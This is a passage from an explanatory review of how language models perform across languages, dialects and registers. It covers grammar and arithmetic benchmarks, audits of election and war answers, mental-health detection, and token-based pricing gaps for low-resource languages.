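In every model family, accuracy is lower for languages with less text. TinyAya, a small model whose developers gave extra weight to low-resource languages, does no better than the others in the bottom group. That group includes Gothic, which is extinct, as well as living languages such as Abkhaz, so the group's average is a poor guide to accuracy for any one community.

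Post-training lowered scores by about three or four points in every group, a proportionally larger loss where the base models scored lower. In the top group, the base models scored 48 points above chance and lost about 7% of that margin. In the bottom group, they scored only 15 points above chance and lost about 18%.

Some of this loss may come from how the researchers measured it. For the base models, they compared the probabilities of two bare sentences. For the post-trained models, they put the same sentences in a chat format, where a sentence with no question before it is unusual. Gemma 4 fell from 85.6% to 76.1% on this measure. But when the researchers asked it directly which of two numbered sentences was correct, its score fell only from 84.4% to 82.3%, so it seems to have kept most of its grammatical ability.

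Other models do better when judged by the probabilities they assign than when asked which sentence is correct. After post-training, Llama 3 gave the correct sentence a higher probability in 79.2% of pairs, but picked it only 57.3% of the time when asked. Chen and Jumelet call this difference the inarticulate gap. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap shrank from 23 points to 4 in the best-resourced languages as model size increased. In the languages with the least text, it was small at every size because the models had learned little about them. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that support it, so the test measures quick judgements.

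When the researchers put a cue such as "This is a sentence in German" before each pair, written in the language being tested, the post-trained models' average rose from 78.3% to 80.6%, with the largest gains in low-resource languages. A cue in English raised the average to 80.1%, so much of the benefit may come from telling the model which language to expect.

The study also gives evidence on first- and second-person forms, which are rare in formal text. Gemma 4 got 14.5% of all the pairs right as a base model but wrong after post-training. The proportion was 11.7% for third-person verbs, 17.1% for second-person verbs and 37.4% for the dual, a form that some languages use for exactly two people. Rarer forms seem more likely to be lost in post-training, which fits the idea that a model learns them less firmly from its corpus.

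### Arabic dialects

Abo Mokh and colleagues hired translators to put the MGSM problems into Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects. They tested 11 models, five of which appear in the table.

| Model | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Jordanian | Saudi | Moroccan | Emirati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 84.4 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 75.2 | 66.4 | 85.6 |
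| Gemma 4 26B | 85.6 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 91.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

Moroccan Arabic was the hardest on average, but the gap varied by model. Qwen 2.5 solved only about half as many problems in Moroccan as in Standard Arabic, while GPT-5.4 scored less than six points lower. The three strongest models did better in Jordanian and Emirati than in Standard Arabic. With 250 problems, a difference of two or three points could be chance, but Gemma 4's six-point lead in Emirati is less likely to be.

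That result is surprising if models learn mostly from formal text, and the translations may partly explain it. Native speakers who reviewed the professional translators' work corrected the translations of 49.6% of the problems in Standard Arabic and 4.0% in Saudi Arabic, mostly where a translator had misread an English phrase for a mathematical relationship. Any mistakes they missed would lower every model's scores in the affected variety.

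The researchers also made a second version with local details. For example, Lloyd, who sells eggs in Toulouse for dollars, became Metwally, who sells them in Cairo for Egyptian pounds. The average score fell from 65.5% to 63.4%, and small models lost the most, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the local version. The researchers take the drop as evidence that cultural context affects reasoning. However, the new version also switched to the numerals common in the eastern Arab world for every variety except Moroccan, which kept the digits that English uses. The Moroccan score fell by only half a point, compared with 3.3 points in Standard Arabic and Egyptian. Unfamiliar digits could explain some of the drop, although the researchers saw only slight changes when they replaced one kind of detail at a time.

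*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open models favor Cairo Arabic over Sa'idi, the less prestigious dialect of southern Egypt. The researchers took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi speech, usually changed one feature to its Cairo form, and checked which version each model gave a higher probability. Four of the models favored the Cairo form about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi. Llama 3.1, the only general multilingual model of the five, did so about half the time. When the researchers added a version with a meaningless form, the models nearly always gave the Sa'idi version a higher probability, so they had learned that Sa'idi is possible Arabic.

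This preference had a much smaller effect on exam questions. In three models, changing one feature from Cairo to Sa'idi Arabic lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points, and changing two or more lowered it by 0.8 to 3.9 points.

Eida and colleagues also compared how NileChat, a model adapted to Egyptian Arabic, answered Cairo and Sa'idi versions of the same questions about Standard Arabic text. Of the questions it answered correctly in the Cairo version, it got only 70% right in the Sa'idi version. In the other direction, the figure was 72%. Most of the loss therefore reflects how easily this model changes its answer when the wording changes, whichever dialect it reads. The dialect features also have little to do with the content of the questions, and the models tested were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

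The Saudi test is the hardest of these and covers the strongest models. Native speakers wrote 31 prompts in Saudi dialect about expressions that are easy to misread. One is a blessing that literally means "may God whiten your face" and is used to thank someone. Another uses a word that looks like "blue" to tell someone to dash to the shop. For each prompt, the experts listed the points a good answer should contain before they saw any model's response. Raters then gave credit for each point and subtracted for errors, so scores can be negative.

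| Model | Average score (%) | Worst prompt | Prompts below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1 | −21.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6 | −44.8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7 | −6.2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7 | −24.2 | 4 |

The most common errors, at 37%, were misleading or unclear explanations, including those in the wrong register. Outright invention made up only 11%.

These scores don't measure what share of Saudi Arabic the models understand. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues tried each prompt on a model beforehand and rewrote or dropped any that it answered perfectly, so the test leaves out what models find easy. With 31 prompts and scores that vary this much, even the ten-point difference between first and last could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't test the models on matching English or Standard Arabic expressions for comparison. The test does show that strong models still make serious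 mistakes with everyday Saudi speech, including some that would embarrass a user.

### When the casual variety does better

In some languages, models do worse in the formal register. Javanese speakers use one set of words, called Ngoko, with friends and a more polite set, Krama, with parents, bosses or strangers. "Me" is *aku* in Ngoko and *kula* in Krama. When the same text was translated into both registers, each version had about 3,700 distinct words, and only about 2,100 of them appeared in both. Aji and Cohn found that every model they tested did better in Ngoko than in Krama on every task.

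They attribute this to the availability of text. Javanese speakers write mostly in Ngoko, which is also the main register of the Javanese Wikipedia. The researchers found no consistent difference in Sundanese and Madurese, which also have polite and casual registers. People use the polite forms of those languages more often, including online.

Bengali is a similar case. Its older literary form, Sadhu, has archaic verb endings and many words from Sanskrit, while Cholito is closer to speech. In *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) gave 7,350 Bengali sentences and their English translations to four programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Each program rates a sentence from −1 to 1, and the error is the absolute difference between its ratings of the two versions.

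| Program | Error on formal Sadhu | Error on colloquial Cholito | Increase for Sadhu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT | 0.459 | 0.292 | 57 |
| Tabularis | 0.239 | 0.161 | 48 |
| mDistilBERT | 0.456 | 0.379 | 21 |
| XLM-T | 0.286 | 0.266 | 8 |

All four models were less consistent on Sadhu, the formal variety of Bengali, than on Cholito, the colloquial one. The label "colloquial" is a little misleading, because most current Bengali writing, including news, is also in Cholito. Even training text made up of formal modern Bengali would contain little Sadhu.

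This evidence is weaker than the Javanese result. The programs are classifiers much smaller than chat models, and the measure shows only whether two ratings agree, and both could be wrong. XLM-T, a model trained on social media posts, has the smallest gap, but it should have the largest if exposure to Sadhu were the whole explanation.

### Scarcity and formality

Formality is a poor predictor of where models will fail. They do worse in formal Javanese (Krama) and formal Bengali, and the strongest ones do better in Jordanian Arabic than in formal Arabic. Scarcity of text fits more of these cases. Grammar scores fall steadily as the amount of text in a language falls, and there is little text in a rarely written register such as Krama, however prestigious the register is.

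*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen et al., 2026) tests what models know about the grammar of 2,660 languages. Its multiple-choice questions, such as where a language puts its adjectives, come from a large atlas of grammar. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than the language's location, family or social situation. GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored highest, with only 36.7% correct, and no model beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer. The link with text is also indirect, because linguists and encyclopedias describe well-resourced languages more fully, often in English, so a model could answer a question about Danish word order without having read much Danish.

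A language's resources do not fully explain how well models perform in it. Aji and Cohn found that models did well in Musi and Banjar, which have few resources and 3 to 4 million speakers each, and no better in Sundanese, which has 32 million. Musi and Banjar are close relatives of Indonesian, so a model can probably use its Indonesian to understand them. Similarity to a related language helps less with expressions used in only one region. About two-thirds of the 111 models that Beauchemin and colleagues tested did significantly worse on Québec idioms than on standard French ones.

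The evidence that some registers of a language are scarce in training data is indirect. The researchers inferred how much Ngoko and Krama, or Sadhu and Cholito, the models were trained on from how people usually write, and did not count it. The inference is reasonable, but it risks attributing every weak score to a shortage of text that no one has measured.

### English in post-training

Some of the gap could come from post-training, which developers do mostly in English. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues tested this with 220 training runs in *English is Not All You Need* (April 2026). Each run gave one of five base models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, instruction training on arithmetic or on calling software tools. The examples were translations of the same material, in 22 mixtures of one to ten languages.

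Adding one language to English-only training raised the typical score in that language by 8.4 points on arithmetic and 9.3 on tool calls. Scores also rose in languages outside the training mixture, by 1.6 and 3.4 points respectively, and in English, by 3.4 and 0.9. Adding more languages usually helped or did no harm, but the smallest model got slightly worse at tool calls.

The researchers then trained models on nine languages, leaving out the test language. In Spanish and Japanese, these models did about as well as models trained on English plus the test language. For low-resource languages, leaving out the test language lowered scores significantly in more than a third of cases.

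These runs show that post-training can create part of a language gap and can also reduce it, without any new pretraining text. Some of the gain might come from the larger amount of training text, because every added language brought its own copy of the examples, and a mixture of ten languages had ten times as much text as English alone. However, the researchers kept the best version of each model according to a validation test and did not simply train for longer. They also trained each model for a single task, which limits the result because the post-training of a commercial chatbot is far broader.

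### Translated questions and split words

The arithmetic table suggests that the test itself creates some of the gaps between languages. Gemma 3 did worse in French and Japanese than in Telugu, Bengali or Swahili, although French and Japanese each have far more text on the web. A shortage of French text is very unlikely to explain the low French score. Faulty translations could easily produce this pattern, and so could a scoring program that misses correct answers because of how a language writes numbers.

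Jan-Thorsten Peter and colleagues found both kinds of fault in MGSM and produced a corrected version. When they tested leading models on it, most of the gap between languages disappeared. Abo Mokh and colleagues started from the corrected version, but Takase and Honda used the original, so the gaps they report are probably too large.

Translated tests also keep the subject matter of the original. Takase and Honda point out that MMLU, the source of many multilingual tests, includes questions on US history and US law. A low score on the Swahili version may mean that a model reads Swahili badly, or only that it has trouble connecting an American topic with Swahili words.

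Tokenization is another possible cause. Lia and Roy Dipta cite a study by Bhowmik and colleagues that traces weak results in Bengali to tokenizers that break its script into too many pieces. But this can't be the main factor everywhere. Qwen 3 scored almost ten points higher in Telugu than in Swahili, even though tokenizers usually handle Swahili's Latin alphabet more efficiently than the Telugu script. The amount of training text in each language may have mattered more.

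### English inside the model

Some researchers have looked for a deeper cause by asking whether a model works out its answer in something like English and then converts it. In 2024, Chris Wendler and colleagues examined this in Llama 2. A model normally produces a prediction only after its last layer, but they applied the same final step to the middle layers to see which word each would have predicted. When Llama 2 had to translate a French word into Chinese, the middle layers often gave the highest probability to the English equivalent, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last layers.

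Wendler and colleagues suggested that Llama 2 represents concepts in an abstract form that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages, which would be natural after training on a corpus that was about 90% English. Their finding does not prove that the model reasons in English sentences. The method also depends on the model's vocabulary, which has many more whole English words than Chinese ones.

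Later studies support parts of both readings. In 2025, Lisa Schut, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar found that newer models also pass through English internally when writing French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, mainly for words that carry the meaning of a sentence. They could also steer a model's output more effectively with internal signals taken from English text than with signals taken from text in the language it was writing.

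In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same internal components for "small" and "opposite" in all three languages, and separate ones to produce the word in the right language. English still seemed to be the default output. In another 2025 study, researchers traced small models they had trained on different mixtures of five languages. They also found nearly identical representations across languages, with most of the differences in the later layers.

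The best current description is probably that models process different languages through a shared core that leans towards English. This would help with arithmetic, because a skill learned in English becomes available in other languages. It could also lose some of the meaning of a word with no close English equivalent. One of the Saudi prompts concerns a word that praises someone as both well-mannered and socially skilled, and the typical mistake is to reduce it to "nice". Processing the word through English would produce that mistake, but so would a lack of Saudi text, and the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings.

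In 2026, Abo Mokh and colleagues traced how Gemma 4 processed their Arabic problems and found that the translated and localised versions of a problem often took different internal paths, even when the model was about equally accurate on both. Changing the names, money and digits was enough to cause this, so the shared core does not process all wordings of a problem the same way. Also in 2026, Dhaliwal and colleagues found that models solved arithmetic in English about as well after further training on six or more other languages as after further training that included English. The models had already seen a great deal of English in pretraining.

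### Why a score does not identify its cause

Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 both trained on a much higher share of English than Common Crawl contains. Gemma 3 still scored ten points higher on the Swahili problems, so a bias towards English doesn't determine the Swahili score by itself. Gemma 3's training may have included more or better Swahili, or its post-training may have covered arithmetic in more languages. Google and Alibaba do not publish the figures that would explain the gap.

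Chen and Jumelet face the same problem on a larger scale. No developer of the models they tested had released its training data, so they sorted languages by their amount of text in Common Crawl. A developer may have used much more or less of a language than the crawl suggests. By the researchers' measure, TinyAya lost 1.4% of its above-chance accuracy in post-training and Gemma 4 lost 30.9%, but the developers do not document their recipes, and the models differ in tokenizer, chat format and architecture. Chen and Jumelet conclude that isolating the effect of post-training would require applying different recipes to one base model.

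When developers release both a base model and its chat version, researchers can partly check where a weakness in a language comes from. If the base model is already weak, post-training can't be the cause, although the tokenizer or the test still could be. If only the chat version is weak, the cause is post-training or how the test presents its questions. Researchers can't make this comparison for most commercial models, including the four in the Saudi test, because their developers offer only the finished version.

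## Effects on the people who use these languages

A gap in test scores matters to people when a chatbot gives them a worse answer, takes longer to reply or costs more. Audits measure answer quality, and token counts show how much slower and more expensive chatbots are in some languages.

### Which populations have little text

*How well does AI speak your language?* (World Bank, August 2026), by the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler, compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. The languages of wealthy countries are well represented, but those spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are not, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Mahler expects AI models to be least useful where information is already hard to get.

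Common Crawl has far more pages per speaker for Japanese and German than for Hindi and Tagalog, which fits that pattern. Income explains only part of the difference, though. Spanish and Arabic speakers both live mostly in middle-income countries, but Spanish has nearly four times as many pages per speaker.

Within a country, the people who depend most on the local language are often those who had the least schooling in English or French. A bilingual lawyer in Manila can switch to English when a model answers poorly in Tagalog, but many of the lawyer's clients can't.

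### Voting questions in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism, tested six chatbot models in June 2026, before the US midterm elections (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). It asked each model 20 questions for each of ten states, once in English and once in Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 questions were practical, such as whether people in the state can vote by mail. The other five contained a false or misleading claim, for example about voting machines.

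Analysts compared the practical answers with reference answers they had compiled from official sources. An answer passed if it was correct, up to date and complete enough for a voter to act on. The pass rate was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

| Model | Passed in English (%) | Passed in Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84 | under 64 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66 | about 56 |
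| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64 | about 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

Incomplete answers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the difference between English and Spanish. Spanish answers often got the main point right but left out a deadline, or the option of casting a provisional ballot without identification. Outdated or wrong answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. On whether people can vote by mail, 77% of English answers passed, compared with 42% of Spanish ones. Some Spanish answers translated election terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

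The gap almost disappeared when a question contained a false claim. The models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues think models do well on claims that news organisations have already checked at length.

A shortage of Spanish training text is unlikely to explain the gap, because Spanish is among the languages with the most text on the web. Web search may matter more. Only about a third of the practical answers that cited no source passed, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones did. About 3% of English answers to false claims cited no source, compared with one in six Spanish answers. If the models also searched less often when a practical question was in Spanish, that would explain part of the gap.

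The researchers asked each question only once, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time. With 900 practical answers in each language, the overall gap is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's seven-point gap could be. They chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the safeguards of the consumer apps, and typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. All the questions were tidy and self-contained, so the audit doesn't measure how chatbots handle Spanish as people text it, often with English mixed in.

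### Persian answers about a war

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation*, a comparison of language models' answers in English and Persian, in July 2026. Researchers had asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 about antisemitism and the war with Iran in March, shortly after the United States and Israel entered that war. They wrote the questions from the point of view of someone who had come across conspiracy theories.

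Gemini nearly always acknowledged in English that the Iranian government spreads antisemitism, but rarely did so in Persian. Another question used a common Persian insult that means roughly "Jewlike". Gemini's English answers identified the term as antisemitic, while its Persian answers mostly discussed the interests and strategies of states. ADL suggests that the word is common in the Persian text models are trained on, and that objections to it are rare there.

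Some Persian answers were also out of date. Claude told one Persian-speaking user that there was officially no direct war between the United States and Iran, when its English answers already reported American casualties. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none.

The war's absence from the Persian answers is weak evidence about how much Persian text the models trained on. The war began on 28 February, too late for any of these models to learn about it in pretraining, so the English answers must have relied on web search. The Persian answers probably relied on it less, as the Spanish election answers seem to have done. Developers could correct that without new training text. The softer treatment of an insult is more likely to come from the training text, or from the people who rated answers in post-training, but ADL did not test either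 explanation.

ADL gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. Its researchers read the answers and described patterns, using another AI model's summaries as a starting point. They read the Persian answers in an English translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same family as one of those tested. A native speaker checked a random sample of only 20. The translation could have softened some of the language.

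The report also gets some details wrong. It says there were 800 answers, but eight questions asked ten times of four models in two languages make 640. Ten questions would make 800, and one of its tables refers to a tenth question. It also attributes the same Persian phrase about a hypothetical war to Gemini in the summary and to Claude in the appendix. These errors make its comparisons between models less reliable, but they do not remove the contrast between the English and Persian examples it prints.

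### Signs of depression in everyday posts

Someone thinking about suicide may say so in a post or chat, usually in the first person and in colloquial language. A system that misses the signs can leave that person without help.

Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven models on eight collections of posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Six collections came from X, but most of the posts are in the other two, from Thai blogs and the Russian network VKontakte. The models judged whether the writer of each post showed signs of depression or, in some collections, suicidal thoughts. The researchers then repeated the test on the same posts after a translation program had turned them into English and back into the original language.

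The table covers six of the eight collections and the two strongest models. It shows F1 scores, from 0 to 1, with the models reasoning step by step. The second column estimates how closely the translated posts kept the meaning of the originals, where 1 is the closest match.

| Posts | Similarity after translation | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, translated | Claude 3.5, original | Claude 3.5, translated |
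|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, suicidal thoughts | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Russian, depression | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Bengali, depression | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Arabic, suicidal thoughts | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Thai, suicidal thoughts | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Spanish, suicidal thoughts | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

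Translation lowered every score, but GPT-4o lost exactly 0.07 on all eight collections and Claude exactly 0.06, although the translation preserved much more of the Portuguese than of the Spanish. Drops measured separately on eight collections should vary more. Raihan and colleagues write that Spanish and Arabic lost more than Portuguese, which these scores contradict. It is plausible that translation lowers scores, but the reported size of the drop is doubtful.

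The scores on the original posts look high for colloquial text, but the task may be easier than it sounds. On one Arabic collection, an older program that works from word frequencies reached 0.95, matching the best language model. A model may therefore score well just by recognising certain words, and it might miss someone who describes despair without using them.

F1 also doesn't show how many people at risk a system misses, which is the error that matters most here. If 95% of the posts a system flags come from people at risk, but it finds only 77% of the people at risk, its F1 score is 0.85. A system that finds 95% of the people at risk, but whose alarms are correct only 77% of the time, also scores 0.85. The first system misses 23 of every 100 people at risk, and the second misses 5. Raihan and colleagues publish only F1, so a crisis service cannot work out from their results how many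 people it would miss.

They also did not test English, so their scores can't show whether the models do worse in the other languages. Xu and Abdullah (2026) did include English in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*. They created 12 fictional patients with different degrees of depression and generated interviews with them in four languages. Other models then read the interviews with two patients and judged which was more severely depressed. Guessing would be right about half the time.

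| Judging model | English (%) | Mandarin (%) | Hindi (%) | Bengali (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 86 | 88 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 85 | 83 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98 | 85 | 67 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 76 | 65 | 45 |

The two larger models did nearly as well in Bengali as in English, so the Bengali interviews must have contained the necessary information, which the smaller models failed to use. Some of the smaller models' errors were serious. When DeepSeek-R1 8B was wrong in Bengali, it usually confused patients in different severity categories. Organisations that have little money, or that must keep patients' data on their own computers, are likely to choose models of this size.

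These interviews are synthetic, and each percentage is based on at most 66 comparisons among the same 12 patients. Real patients might describe their symptoms less clearly, or in ways that depend more on local culture, in which case the larger models could also do worse.

### The price of the same text

Companies that offer models to developers usually charge by the token, so the same text costs more in a language that needs more tokens. Arimbur and colleagues counted the tokens in about 2,000 sentences professionally translated into the languages of India. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, did the same for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Both works come from companies that develop tokenizers, but the texts and tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the counts. With OpenAI's newer tokenizer, Hindi needed 1.57 and 1.53 times as many tokens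 as English in the two texts.

The example below calculates the bill for a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a month. It uses Arimbur and colleagues' assumption that the average chat in English has 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At GPT-5's list price on 5 November 2026, the 80 million input tokens cost $100 ($1.25 per million) and the 40 million output tokens cost $400 ($10 per million). The English bill is therefore $500 a month, and the bill in another language is $500 times its token ratio.

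The last column shows how much text, in equivalent English tokens, fits in a context window of 128,000 tokens, the most that GPT-4o can take into account at once.

| Language | Tokens relative to English, GPT-4 tokenizer | Tokens relative to English, GPT-4o and GPT-5 tokenizer | Monthly bill on GPT-5 | Text that fits in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | $500 | 128,000 |
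| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.23 | $615 | 104,000 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | $710 | 90,000 |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | $785 | 82,000 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 2.16 | 2.13 | $1,065 | 60,000 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | $1,570 | 41,000 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | $2,505 | 26,000 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | $3,380 | 19,000 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | $6,860 | 9,000 |

The figures for Hindi, Odia and Santali come from Arimbur and colleagues, and the rest come from Câmara. Odia and Santali are languages of eastern India. Odia has more than 35 million speakers and Santali about 7 million.

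With a smaller effective context window, earlier parts of a long conversation drop out sooner, or the chatbot has room for fewer documents. Replies also take longer because a model writes one token at a time. At the same number of tokens per second, an Amharic answer takes nearly seven times as long as an English one.

Real bills would differ because the calculation assumes that the chatbot replies in the user's language and that customer chats split into tokens in the same proportions as translated sentences and legal articles. Instructions that the developer keeps in English would cost the same whatever the user's language, which would narrow the gap.

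The number of tokens a language needs relative to English also depends on the kind of text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English for programming lessons, compared with 3.14 for the human-rights text. The translated lessons kept error messages and command names in English, which probably lowered the figure. Bengali explanations written mostly in Bengali script needed 1.79 times as many tokens as English, but the ratio was 1.50 to 1.55 when the researchers included explanations with more English.

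*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) gives a ratio of only 1.85 for Yoruba, but it measures tokens per word. This makes a language look cheaper than it is if it uses more words for the same content. Zulu expresses more in each word, and its ratio is 2.26 by this measure but 1.62 in Câmara's count for the same text. Comparisons of users' bills should therefore use token counts for the same text.

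Everyday writing can need fewer tokens than formal writing. Many people in India type Hindi in Latin letters and mix it with English. Arimbur and colleagues found that social media posts in this style need 1.28 times as many tokens as their English translations on the newer tokenizer, compared with 1.57 for formal Hindi in its own script. Writing a Hindi sentence in Latin letters cut its tokens by 60% with GPT-4's tokenizer, but it makes little difference with the newer one.

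The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does. Handling the same chats in Odia would cost about $54 a month on Sarvam 105B, an Indian model with a tokenizer designed for Indian languages. That is a ninth of the price of the English service on GPT-5, though Arimbur and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers.

Prices in dollars add another burden in countries with weak currencies. Somide notes that a dollar cost about 900 Nigerian naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, so a Nigerian company would pay about 51% more naira for the same service.

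### Arguments that the gaps are unfair

One argument is that the quality of an answer should depend on what the person needs, not on how much text exists in their language. Two voters in Minnesota face the same deadline whether they ask about it in English or in Spanish, and a wrong answer can keep either of them from voting. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore ask developers to check whether answers in other languages are as complete as English ones. No developer can offer equal quality in thousands of languages at once, so the argument is strongest for widely spoken languages and for subjects such as voting, health and emergencies.

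Another argument is that text is often scarce because governments kept languages out of the institutions that produce writing. New Zealand's Native Schools Act of 1867 required schools for Māori children to teach in English as far as practicable, and Norway restricted the use of Sámi in its schools from the late nineteenth century. A corpus that represents each language in proportion to its web pages carries the effects of those policies into language models. Developers did not cause the scarcity, but they choose how much of each language to train on. Qwen's training data has a large share of Chinese, for example, and LLM-jp's has a large share of Japanese.

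Speakers also have an interest in who controls their texts and recordings. Zaghouani proposes that dialect communities help decide what a collection covers, how annotators label it and when it is released. Because some communities face political danger or discrimination, he recommends different levels of access for different users. Restricting access can conflict with the demand for equal quality, because a community that withholds its texts may get a weaker model. Zaghouani's proposal would leave that choice to the community, which has no say when developers collect its texts by crawling the web.

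Systems can harm people by treating colloquial speech as a mistake. Zaghouani cites studies from 2019 and 2020 in which hate-speech detectors flagged features of dialect as offensive and speech recognition made more errors with speakers of African American English. A language model can also replace local forms with standard ones when it drafts or tidies a dialect text. Each change may be too small to notice, but the changes add up, and later models may train on the result. Zaghouani recommends keeping the original spelling of every text and recording any standardisation separately, so that others can reverse it. He does not measure how fast these changes accumulate, but several Arabic models favour Cairo forms in southern Egyptian sentences, which suggests that the risk is real.

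### Replies to these arguments

The training experiments support the claim that English text also helps a model in other languages, provided the amount of text in those languages stays the same. However, skills such as arithmetic carried over far better than local knowledge, and English can't supply the everyday forms of another language. Users aren't guaranteed the benefit either, since models in ISD's audit that gave complete answers in English left out parts of the same answer in Spanish. The benefit to other languages is a good reason to include English text, but it doesn't justify accepting the gap in performance.

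People could also translate their questions into English, or a chatbot could do it for them. This can help a lot where a model is very weak, as it did for GPT-4o in Inuktitut. Translation works less well for colloquial text, and scores were much lower for spoken Nheengatu than for dictionary sentences. The mental-health study also suggests some loss from translation, but it translated every post twice, and a service that only translated into English might lose less. For election questions, a chatbot could search official sources in English and then answer in Spanish. This would put the burden on the developer and avoid excluding people who can't write in English.

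The gaps between languages are narrowing on average. The strongest models now score much more evenly across languages on translated tests, and the newer OpenAI tokenizer cut the token ratio for Hindi by two-thirds. But the ratio for Nigerian Pidgin hardly moved, and the ratio for Santali rose. Somide found that Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer uses 2.47 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English, compared with 7.36 times for OpenAI's, so the high price of using models in Amharic is not inevitable. N'Ko, a script for several West African languages, needed nearly nine times as many tokens per word as English with both tokenizers.

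Audits of election answers are less encouraging. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes a 2024 test in which journalists and researchers asked five models the same 25 questions in English and Spanish. More than half of the Spanish answers and 43% of the English ones contained incorrect information, according to Fortune (2024). In ISD's audit two years later, 18% of Spanish answers and 12% of English ones were outdated or wrong. The questions and scoring differ too much to calculate a trend. Errors seem to have become less common in both languages, but Spanish speakers still got more of them. GPT-5.5's small gap suggests that a developer can nearly eliminate the difference between languages, at least for a language with as much text as Spanish.

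The objection about consent is the hardest to answer, because formal corpora lack conversation and most conversation is private. Xu and Abdullah note that privacy rules already make it difficult to collect real clinical conversations outside English. They tried using invented patients instead, with mixed results, because changing a patient's nationality and language did not reliably preserve the signs of depression. Scraping private messages to improve a model in Bengali would harm the people the model was supposed to help.

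The objection applies to scraping, however, not to collecting conversation with permission. The Nheengatu translation system became much better at translating speech after its developers added a few thousand sentence pairs. About a third of these were transcribed conversation, though the conversation may not account for all the gain. A collection of that size is small enough for speakers to record, review and withdraw. It is unknown whether a few thousand sentences would help a general chatbot as much, and larger collections would make it harder to give every speaker that control.
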